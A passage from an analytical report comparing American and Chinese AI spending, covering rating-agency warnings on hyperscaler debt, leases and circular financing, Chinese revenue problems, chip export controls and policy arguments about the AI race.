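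Later evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Chinese spending doubled in 2026, so budgets did not stay small. Product quality also held up better than the argument implies. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, months earlier than Anthropic's chief executive had expected. Even large American companies had started to use Chinese models because they were cheap and good enough.

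Good AI products are much less likely to bring in revenue in China. According to Expansión, Artificial Analysis estimated that most Chinese models cost $0.04–0.50 per task, while Anthropic's Claude models cost $2–4. Many Chinese models are open, so other companies can run them without paying the developer. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese companies and consumers rarely pay for software and that all the leading chatbots were free. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or about $50 million a year, so most of ByteDance's $4 billion of AI revenue must come from elsewhere.

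DeepSeek's prices are low, but it reportedly keeps 83% of what developers pay for access to its models after covering the direct costs of running them, about the same share as Anthropic. Alibaba's cloud business, however, had an adjusted profit margin of only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with operating margins of 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 34% at Google's. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26%, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%.

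Most Chinese developers and cloud companies raised prices in 2026. ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan, which provoked an immediate backlash from users who feared the free version would get worse. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from services built on Kimi K3. Foreign customers already provide more than half of Moonshot's revenue and 61% of MiniMax's, so sales abroad may be the easiest way out of the loop, as long as foreign governments allow them.

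Wright told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip shortages in the long run. Tencent's accounts suggest that chips mattered more in 2025. In the September quarter that year, the company had 102 billion yuan more cash than debt and free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan, yet its capex fell by 24%, which Rhodium attributes to difficulty getting AI chips. A year later, with more chips available, Tencent spent more than six times as much and ran short of cash flow.

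Chip shortages also worsen the financing problem. Sellers on the Chinese second-hand site Goofish were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to UDN's summary of the New York Times report. New American export rules could raise such prices further. But if the rules stopped Chinese companies from buying or renting advanced chips altogether, their capex might fall and their free cash flow improve, even as their models fell further behind.

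### UBS's argument that a Chinese bubble was unlikely

In December 2025 Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, argued that an AI bubble was unlikely in China because companies there were spending cautiously. Liu reported that capex took 50% of operating cash flow at big Chinese cloud companies and 71% at their American counterparts.

Xiong also saw no circular financing in China, arguing that parent companies funded the country's leading AI developers from their own cash flow. In a circular deal, one company invests in another, which uses the money to buy the investor's products, and this can make demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia, for example, agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to spend it on Nvidia chips.

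Xiong's point about caution largely no longer holds, based on the 2026 accounts. In the September quarter, Alibaba's capex was about three times its operating cash flow, and Tencent's capex payments were 25 times its operating cash flow. Without the prepayments, Tencent's payments were 73% of operating cash flow, still slightly above the American average that Xiong had used as a contrast.

His point about funding is also weaker. Parent companies no longer have spare cash flow, and independent developers have raised large sums from outside investors. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu back several of China's leading AI developers, which are major customers for the hyperscalers' compute. When an investor's money pays for its own cloud services, the deal is circular in the way Xiong described. Nobody has published how much of the developers' spending is funded this way.

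Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have already fallen much as they would if a bubble had burst. But a fall in share prices does far less damage than a wave of defaults, and there has been no such wave among the big technology companies. AI will also make up only about 1.5–2% of all investment in China even in 2027, according to Huxiu. A sharp cut in AI spending would hurt shareholders, leasing firms and some banks, but would probably not cause a national recession by itself. Xiong's argument is therefore stronger for the Chinese economy than for the companies doing the spending.

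## Credit and market analysis of whether American companies are overspending

While Chinese companies may run short of money before they catch up, the risk for American companies is that they can raise enough to build far more computing capacity than customers will pay for. In 2026 the three big rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, all warned about this risk, although they still rate most of the American companies as very safe borrowers.

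### What the spending has to earn

Moody's expects six American companies to spend $785 billion in 2026. At the rate in Epoch AI's cost model, about 22 cents a year for each dollar invested, that spending would cost them about $176 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, or 60% of that. Chinese model revenue covers only about a third of the equivalent Chinese cost, so American companies are proportionally closer to earning their money back. But the American shortfall is larger in dollars, at about $71 billion a year compared with about $20 billion for China. Like the Chinese estimate, the American one omits some costs. It also omits income from advertising and ordinary cloud services.

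A cheaper rival makes it harder to close the shortfall, because a data centre's costs barely fall when prices do. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. If it brought in $11 billion and competition then cut prices by 30%, revenue would fall to $7.7 billion and the owner would lose $0.8 billion a year. Closing the site would be worse, since running it costs only about $0.9 billion a year and most of the rest is money already spent. Owners in this position keep selling below full cost, which holds prices down for everyone else.

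Chinese developers add to this pressure by giving away models that others charge for. The Week's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* cites the Financial Times' view that open-weight models have brought intense price competition in both the US and China. In January 2026, S&P warned that Chinese competition was pushing down prices and threatening American investment plans, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026). Customers can also switch to Chinese models if an American product becomes too expensive or unavailable. Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller rating agency, noted that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was temporarily suspended, and judged GLM-5.2 close to the leading Western models.

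### Borrowing by six American companies

On 22 July 2026 Moody's published *Hyperscalers' asset-heavy model spurs borrowing, equity sales*, a study of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies once needed relatively little capital, because software costs almost nothing to copy. CNBC (2026) reported that they now have about $460 billion of direct debt. That debt equals about seven months of their expected capital spending for the year, a modest amount for such profitable companies.

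The six companies' lease commitments were much larger, at $1.2 trillion. More than $820 billion of that was for leases that had not begun because the data centres were still under construction. The companies were also selling shares, and Alphabet alone announced an $85 billion sale in June.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers almost the same companies, with SpaceX in place of CoreWeave. S&P expects the group to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Its forecast of more than $1.3 trillion in capex for 2027 is the highest of the current forecasts. Analysts' average forecast is $1.2 trillion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and in July Moody's forecast about $1 trillion. The forecasts cover different lists of companies, but the $300 billion difference between the highest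 and lowest is more than anyone expects China to spend that year.

### Why analysts count leases as debt

A company that leases a data centre has to pay its landlord every year, just as a company that borrows to build one has to pay its lender, and missing either payment can lead to default. Moody's therefore adds leases to a company's debt and treats the rent as interest. A company that leases also has fewer assets to sell or borrow against in a crisis, because it doesn't own the building.

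Moody's set out this reasoning in February in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). At the end of 2025, the five largest companies had committed to pay $662 billion on leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier and equal to 113% of all the debt Moody's then attributed to them.

Lease totals look somewhat larger than equivalent debt because they add up future payments without discounting them. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years totals $15 billion, but at 5% interest it is worth about $10.4 billion today. Even if discounting cut the $820 billion by a third, the remaining $550 billion or so would exceed the direct debt of all six companies.

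American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but some AI leases now last only about as long as the chips, with options to renew. A landlord would be reluctant to build something so specialised for a tenant that might leave after four years, so the tenant often gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount.

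Meta signed leases of this kind for a data-centre campus it will start to occupy in 2029. It committed to $12.3 billion of rent over four years, with options to stay for up to 20. It also guaranteed the campus's value, initially at $28 billion and at lower amounts over time. If Meta left when the guarantee stood at $25 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it would owe $10 billion.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee, and accounting rules allow this. A company has to count the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood of more than 70%. It has to count a payout on the guarantee only if the payout is probable. If Meta thinks it is 60% likely to renew, renewal is not certain enough to count and leaving is not probable, so both costs stay out of the accounts even though Meta will have to do one or the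 other.

Experts disagree about how to treat such deals. Meta's auditor found it "especially challenging" to decide whether the venture that owns the campus belonged on Meta's own balance sheet, according to IFR, a bond-market publication. IFR also reported that Moody's and another leading rating agency disagree on the question. Moody's has said it may count its own estimate of the likely payments as part of a company's debt.

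### The weakest borrowers

Moody's thought it unlikely that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta would soon lose their investment-grade ratings, and thought the immediate pressure was on Oracle and CoreWeave. The table gives Moody's ratings from February and July 2026 and S&P's from July to October. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists most of the S&P ratings. Junk means any rating below investment grade.

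| Company | Moody's | S&P | Steps above junk (Moody's, S&P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | AAA | 10, 10 |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | AA+ | 8, 9 |
| Amazon | A1 | AA | 6, 8 |
| Meta | Aa3 | AA−, negative outlook | 7, 7 |
| Oracle | Baa2, negative outlook | BBB− | 2, 1 |
| CoreWeave | Ba3 | B | already junk |

S&P cut Oracle's rating on 9 July because of rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers, according to FactSet (2026). Quirke reports that S&P had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, and now expected a cash deficit of about $42 billion in the year to May 2027. S&P also estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of customer orders. OpenAI's share is about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year. If OpenAI paid late or less, Oracle would still owe the full rent on the data centres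 it had leased to serve OpenAI.

Oracle generated $32.0 billion of cash from its operations in its last fiscal year and spent $55.7 billion on capex. By the end of August it had $125 billion of debt, nearly twice its shareholders' equity, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*. In early November it sold another $10 billion of bonds, at interest rates of 7% to 8.65%, and $10 billion of shares at 11% below the market price. Its share price fell by almost 9% in a day. Lenders were keener than shareholders, with orders for the bonds peaking at $38 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*, which also reported that the longest bonds paid about as much as junk bonds usually do.

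CoreWeave came under much greater stress in October, when yields on some of its bonds rose to 15–16% and the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default reached about 12% of the amount insured, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. The roundup puts CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion, while Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* puts it at $35 billion or more. The larger figure may include other liabilities.

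The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reported that these insurance prices implied a 60% chance of default. That figure almost certainly covers five years, the usual length of such contracts, so it does not mean that collapse was imminent. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a price of 12% a year implies a default risk of about 18% a year, or 63% over five years. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so the true chance is probably lower.

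CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in its latest reported quarter, to nearly $2.6 billion. Its net loss also more than doubled, to $626 million, largely because of interest. Customers clearly want its chips, but its borrowing costs could grow faster than its income. The shares recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke up for the company. Investors showed little concern about Microsoft or Alphabet.

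### Meta's cash flow

Meta is a much stronger company than Oracle, but its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the September quarter of 2025 to $0.8 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the following quarter.

Meta's free cash flow fell over the year entirely because capex rose, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Operating cash flow grew from about $30.0 billion to $32.8 billion. Meta also took a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, which halved its operating margin, but it will pay the settlement over many years (Meta, 2026). Tencent's free cash flow deficit in the same quarter was about $10 billion, nearly five times Meta's, on less than half the revenue.

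On 30 October, S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's rating to negative, which means it may downgrade the company within about two years. It expects much larger cash flow deficits ahead, of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026). The 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with Meta's last two quarters, so S&P must expect a very expensive fourth quarter or use a stricter measure of cash flow.

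S&P argued that Meta had fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Meta is only now planning a cloud business that could rent out spare capacity. Meta disagreed, citing "significant product and business opportunities". It has also disclosed more than $800 billion of future spending commitments, almost half of them for leases that have not begun, according to The Business Times' *Meta's rating outlook cut to negative by S&P on AI spending* (2026).

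Meta held $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, roughly the same as its long-term debt. This would not cover the $110 billion of deficits that S&P forecasts over two years, and Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares. Moody's July judgement about the four strongest companies has still held up so far, because even a one-step downgrade would leave Meta six steps above junk.

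### Loans that fall due in 2027 to 2029

Companies usually repay large loans by taking out new ones rather than from income, which works only if someone will lend at a rate they can afford. In October 2026, Moody's warned that many loans would fall due between 2027 and 2029 and that weaker borrowers might struggle to replace them, Reuters reported. A company that replaces a $10 billion loan at 7% with one at 12% pays another $500 million a year in interest.

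Many of these loans come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The investment firm Carlyle estimated that private credit might have to provide about $1 trillion for AI compute, more than half of all the money these funds now manage, according to KSL. Carlyle advised lenders to set limits on their exposure to AI before the boom goes further.

About 17% of the 607 borrowers that Moody's tracks already defer some interest by adding it to their debt. A $100 million loan at 12% interest grows to about $125 million after two years without payments. The 607 borrowers probably come from many industries, so this figure is mainly evidence that private lenders had some weak loans before AI borrowing reached its peak.

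Some AI companies will have to replace old loans while they are still taking out new ones, because their free cash flow could stay negative for years. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the first half of 2028, and S&P thinks Meta's could stay negative beyond 2028. The research firm CreditSights told Mint that CoreWeave is likely to use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years.

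### Circular financing

Moody's also warned in both July and October about circular financing, which can link more than two companies.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker now has its $10 billion back and owns part of the developer, in return for chips that may have cost it $3 billion to make. The chipmaker and the cloud company have each reported $10 billion of revenue, although nobody outside the three companies has paid for anything.

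Such a deal can be sensible. If the developer builds products that people buy, their payments will replace the investor's money. If it doesn't, the developer runs out of cash, the cloud company loses its customer and stops buying chips, and the chipmaker loses its sales and the value of its shares. A lender that had spread its loans across the three companies would find that they all depended on the developer's success.

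Real arrangements are more complicated but have similar links. Hyperscalers have invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend heavily on the hyperscalers' cloud services. Moody's found that such deals account for some of the hyperscalers' order backlogs. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and sells it chips. Until April 2032, Nvidia has also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. This protects CoreWeave's lenders, but Nvidia would have to pay for unused capacity when demand for its chips was probably weak.

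How much circular money inflates demand depends on how much AI developers earn from outside customers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the September quarter, according to The Daily Upside, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's customers therefore now pay it more than it spends on compute. Some of them are start-ups that are themselves spending investors' money, but the money clearly comes from far more than a few companies.

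### Fitch's warning of a market correction

In July 2026, Fitch named an AI-related fall in share prices as one of the two main short-term risks to credit worldwide, alongside the conflict between the United States and Iran. A report in The Standard (2026) called this the bluntest warning so far from a major rating agency.

Fitch pointed out that American shares were nearly as expensive as in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Its measure divides share prices by average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The long average smooths out good and bad years, but it also makes shares look expensive when profits have recently grown fast, as they have at the largest technology companies. A high ratio also doesn't show when prices will fall, since shares were expensive for several years before the dotcom crash.

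Bond markets are also heavily exposed. Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX issued $182 billion of investment-grade bonds, and American corporate bond sales rose by 26% in the first half of 2026, largely because of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that S&P counted $225 billion by mid-year for a longer list of companies, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, and warned that investors were "growing leery" and demanding higher interest.

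A fall in share prices would weaken both investment in computing equipment and household spending in the United States. Fitch estimates that this investment added 1.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, though the figure probably does not subtract imports, and rising share prices have encouraged households to spend. Fitch calculated that the United States would go into recession if American shares fell by 35% in six months and shares elsewhere fell by 15%, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*.

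Some of the executives doing the spending share these worries. OpenAI's chief executive has said that "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI", and the head of Alphabet has acknowledged "elements of irrationality", according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). Both still expect AI to transform the economy. These views are compatible, since railways and the internet also changed the world even though many of their early investors were ruined.

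### How cheap Chinese models affect share prices

The clearest example of a Chinese model moving American share prices came in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, reducing the company's value by nearly $600 billion.

DeepSeek's R1 suggested that companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. That could lower Nvidia's share price even though the company had not lost any orders, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. S&P Global Ratings' *China's DeepSeek Triggers Cycle Of Disruption* (2025) concluded that the model was upending assumptions about what AI costs and had turned an arms race into a more even contest.

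The fear of falling chip sales soon proved wrong. By early September, according to The Japan Times (2025), Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion, almost 40% more than after the sell-off. American technology companies did not cut their infrastructure spending and are on course to nearly double it in 2026. Cheaper models can raise demand for chips, because people use AI for more tasks when each one costs less.

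Nvidia's recovery doesn't show whether American companies are overspending, because Nvidia sells chips to whoever builds data centres and can do well even if its customers never earn their money back. Cheap models are a greater threat to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to charge enough to pay for their compute, and to companies such as Oracle that depend on those developers. A cloud company with many customers is in a better position, because it can also earn money by running Chinese open-weight models.

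Competition from China has continued to unsettle investors. When Fitch published its warning in July 2026, AI-linked shares in Asia were falling sharply, partly because of new evidence of Chinese progress. The price competition that Chinese developers helped to start has also hurt them. By November, Chinese AI and chip shares had lost about $480 billion of market value, The Week reported, citing Reuters. Analysts blamed low prices, weak demand in China and high valuations.

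### S&P's comparison of the two countries

In November 2026 S&P compared American and Chinese AI across five layers: power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. It placed China ahead in two and behind in two, and found that both countries faced major challenges in the remaining one, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

China clearly leads in power and trails in chips. Infrastructure appears to be a problem for both countries. In the United States, investors' demands for a return limit how many data centres companies can build, while in China local governments may build too many. S&P praised China's speed in turning research into products and its huge home market, so it probably put China ahead in applications and behind in models, although it thought open and proprietary models would most likely coexist. Counting two layers for each country treats the layers as equally important,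 but a shortage of chips holds back every layer above it.

S&P considered a burst AI bubble and mass layoffs the most likely risks over the next three years. It also listed insufficient funding, wasted investment and AI attacks on humans.

Losses would fall on different groups in the two countries. Markets fund most American AI investment, so S&P expects losses there to reach shareholders, technology companies, banks and financial markets around the world. South Korea and Taiwan would lose exports, and Malaysia and Australia would lose data-centre investment. In China, state banks, government funds and local governments would bear more of the cost because they have invested heavily in chipmakers and regional data centres. Private shareholders would still lose money, as they already have, but limits on foreign investment in Chinese markets make the losses less likely to spread abroad.

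World Journal reported that S&P experts at an October event saw less reason to worry about an AI bubble in China than in the United States. One reason was that Chinese companies invested at most a fifth as much as American ones. Another was their steady cash flow, though this is hard to reconcile with Tencent's September quarter. The argument about size is stronger, because less money could be lost if a smaller boom ended.

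### The case that demand justifies the spending

Companies building data centres reply that customers already want more compute than the companies can supply. Moody's accepts much of this, finding that demand remained robust and that long-term contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars should give hyperscalers predictable revenue. Alvarez of S&P described investors the agency met in the first half of 2026 as "constructive but cautious".

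Revenue has grown fast. Anthropic's rose by 140% in the June quarter and another 45% in the September quarter, which implies that it more than tripled in six months. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 41% in the year to the June quarter. Meta's revenue rose by 26% to $64.6 billion in the September quarter, as it showed 10% more advertisements and charged an average of 14% more for each. Meta attributes a substantial part of its advertising growth to AI, so some of its spending may pay off without customers buying an AI product.

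Contracts are weaker evidence than revenue because the customer may be unable to pay. CoreWeave has commitments of $35 billion from Meta and about $22 billion from OpenAI. Meta can almost certainly pay, but OpenAI's ability to pay depends on its growth and on funding from investors.

Gartner, a research firm, is far more pessimistic. It estimates that data-centre operators will need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, and that AI will bring in only $3.6 trillion. It expects more than 80% of the smaller specialised cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, to lose their independence.

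The disagreement is mostly about how long revenue growth will last. If the six companies in Moody's study spend $785 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the equipment and buildings will cost about $400 billion a year, nearly four times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic's latest growth rate of 45% a quarter, their revenue would reach that level in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, it would take about three and a half years. By then, much of the equipment bought in 2026 would be near the end of its useful life, which Moody's puts at four to six years.

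## What economists and strategists conclude for national policy

Economists and strategists give conflicting advice about the gap between American and Chinese AI spending. Some want China to spend more, and others want America to stop China from catching up. A third group thinks both governments are focusing on the wrong measure. A newer dispute is over how far American developers can slow down for safety without losing their lead. The various sides disagree partly because they measure different things, such as money, compute, adoption or months of progress.

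### Whether China must spend more

A July 2026 commentary in Caixin argued that China's risk of falling permanently behind is worse than America's risk of a bubble. An AI model costs money every time someone uses it, whereas an internet platform can serve one more user for almost nothing. The model also runs on hardware that ages quickly, and its existing users don't make it hard for rivals to compete, as a platform's do. The commentary concluded that much of the benefit of AI therefore goes to the rest of the economy, and that private companies invest less than would be best for the country.

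Suppose a hypothetical data centre costs 10 billion yuan, earns its owner 8 billion and saves other businesses 5 billion. The country would gain 3 billion, but the owner would lose 2 billion, so no careful investor would build it. In America, excited shareholders pay for such projects anyway, so the commentary considers the stock market bubble useful. Chinese investors are more cautious, so it recommends using state funds and bank loans instead, and accepts that some projects will be inefficient or duplicated.

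Cheng Shi, chief economist at ICBC International, expects the state's ability to coordinate capital to be China's biggest comparative advantage in AI, according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*.

The evidence on wasted projects seriously weakens this argument, because an idle data centre doesn't benefit anyone. If customers used only 30% of the hypothetical data centre, the rate reported for China's AI capacity in July 2025, its total benefits would fall from 13 billion yuan to 3.9 billion, well below its cost. It would need about 77% use to break even. State money can also feed speculation. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang compares the funding of Chinese AI to a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever is holding it when the drum stops loses.

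The commentary's own explanation for low Chinese investment also weakens its advice, because it includes American chip controls, which bank loans can't remove. Chinese companies have since raised their capex sharply, and Tencent's rose sixfold in a year once more chips were available.

It is also unclear whether a few years of low spending would leave China permanently behind. AI servers last perhaps four to six years, so a company that buys too few in 2026 can buy better ones later. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, despite a long period of lower spending. The damage would be permanent only if being ahead helped a country get further ahead, for example because the best AI models were building even better ones.

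Other economists give China more cautious advice. Shen (2026), in *three warnings of the U.S.'s AI predicament*, told it to beware of capital bubbles and tie AI investment to the real economy. Caixin's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026) pointed to a five-year property slump, falling prices and weak consumer demand as problems that AI spending might not solve. China could also gain from waiting if the American boom ends badly. Chatham House argued that a burst bubble could weaken America's dominance in technology and speed up China's rise.

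The case for more spending looks more or less urgent depending on which spending is counted. The investment bank CICC found that American venture capital investment in AI in 2025 was nearly 30 times China's ($175 billion against $6 billion), and that American big technology companies spent six times as much as Chinese ones, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). But CICC's totals for private and state spending over recent years were $563 billion for the US and $165 billion for China, a ratio of only 3.4.

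China spends less than the US on all three measures, so the case for spending more doesn't depend on which one is used. Chip counts and power data, however, affect what the money should buy. China has idle data centres and plenty of electricity but too few good chips, so another billion yuan would probably do more good in chip and memory factories than in a new computing centre.

### Whether America should keep China short of chips

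Supporters of export controls care mainly about compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire argued that China equals or surpasses America in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that chips are America's one real advantage. He estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would get more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

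McGuire deliberately used high figures for Chinese production, assuming Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates are lower, which makes the effect of the sale look even larger. Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and about three times what it expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese memory. The sale would also add about two-thirds to the 4.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress counted as available to China in 2026.

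His comparison with American data centres is more out of date. He calculated that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a site almost three times as powerful as Colossus 1, then the largest in operation. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had about twice as much compute as one of these hypothetical sites.

McGuire also blamed the chip shortage for Chinese cloud companies' low spending, and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending would hardly grow, raising the ratio of American to Chinese capex from seven to nine by 2027. Chinese spending instead roughly doubled in 2026, with most of the controls still in place.

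China never bought the three million chips, because Beijing limited imports even after Washington allowed the sales. The debate then shifted to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to close several gaps in the controls, which McGuire explained in an interview with ChinaTalk:

- Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence to buy advanced AI chips. Smugglers had used Southeast Asia as a route to China.
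- A company with large numbers of AI chips can rent only a small amount of compute to Chinese customers without a licence, equal to about 800 H100s. The rule also treats it as a past violation if a provider supplied at least half of its compute to Chinese companies.
- Chinese companies need a licence before the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make their more advanced chips, including some for smartphones.

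The limit on rentals is very low. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e outside China. If each owner rented out only 800, Chinese companies would need to rent from nearly 1,300 owners to get the same amount.

But the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rentals from Malaysia to Virginia. They can also legally build their own data centres in America and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). McGuire called the rental gap a huge loophole and said the Commerce Department already had the power to close it.

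The rule has still had a quick effect in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries there, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. They also estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached China. At the efficiency of Colossus 1, that would be about 1.2 million H100e, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips at the end of 2025. With so many restricted chips reaching China, the controls have been weaker in practice than on paper, and better enforcement could matter as much as new rules.

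The usual objection to controls is that they push China to develop its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that America should sell to China and keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on 2 December 2026, offers a way to test this objection. It estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies under two American policies. In one, Washington makes deals and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American hyperscalers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws licences for H200 sales.

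| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave America further ahead in 2030. The estimated ratio of American to Chinese compute is 17 under controls and 5 under deals if that growth is slow, or 5 and 3 if it is fast. If Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and deals keep it slow, the ratio is 5 under either policy. So even his best case only makes the two policies equal in 2030, after several years in which controls kept the gap wider. His argument would be stronger after 2030, when a China with a large chip industry of its own could keep catching up and America would have little left to withhold.

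Beijing's behaviour also weakens Huang's argument. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. China then limited imports of the much better H200 too, which suggests it wants its own chip industry whether or not America sells to it.

Retaliation may be a bigger problem for supporters of controls. China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom also relies on many data-centre components from China. Partly for this reason, Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up somewhere between the two policies.

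The case for controls looks less dramatic when the gap is measured as an absolute difference instead of a ratio. If American compute is the same in every scenario, the 2030 gap ranges from 67% of American compute when the US has 3 times as much as China to 94% when it has 17 times as much. Policy and Chinese production together change the ratio almost sixfold but the absolute gap by only about 40%.

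National totals may also matter less than how many chips a country can gather in one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the leading American models. It projected that America would have about 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but that China could assemble the roughly 100,000 used in the largest American training runs of the time. It predicted that this would become much harder once a single model required millions of chips.

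That point seems to be getting closer. Colossus 2 had 1.48 million H100e in November 2026, about four-fifths of what ChinaTalk counted in all of mainland China at the end of 2025. Judged by the size of the largest single site, the case for controls is stronger in 2026 than it was when American labs trained on 100,000 chips.

### Whether spending on frontier models is the wrong measure

Some analysts think the contest will depend less on who builds the best model than on who uses AI most widely. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from the bank's Center for Geopolitics, describes America as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China bets on cheap models, wide use and AI in physical products. The bank called America's advantage in capital "overwhelming" but judged its overall lead narrower and more fragile than most people assume.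 The productivity gains that would justify the investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole.

Brookings made a similar case, citing Chinese progress in efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Quantization, for example, makes a model more efficient by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per number but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for some laptops. A country short of data-centre chips could therefore run part of its AI on phones, cars and robots, many of which Chinese companies make. Brookings sees a sizeable Chinese advantage in physical uses of AI, although it considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars.

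A later podcast page from Brookings, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), describes America as ahead in software and the most sophisticated models, and China as ahead in physical AI.

In the most systematic comparison, an August 2026 study, Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium compared China with their "G7+" group across eight layers of technology. The group includes the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

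| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, including magnets and batteries | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity, such as mobile networks and subsea cables | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

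China leads in three layers and the G7+ in four. Capital spending counts mainly toward cloud infrastructure, so a spending ratio of five or ten directly affects only that layer. The United States alone would do worse than the G7+, particularly in semiconductors, where it depends on Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Goujon and colleagues conclude that only a coalition can match China's scale.

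The study finds parity between the US and China in AI models, based on both capability and adoption. Cheap open-weight models do well on adoption. On capability alone, parity looks generous to China, since its best models are still several months behind.

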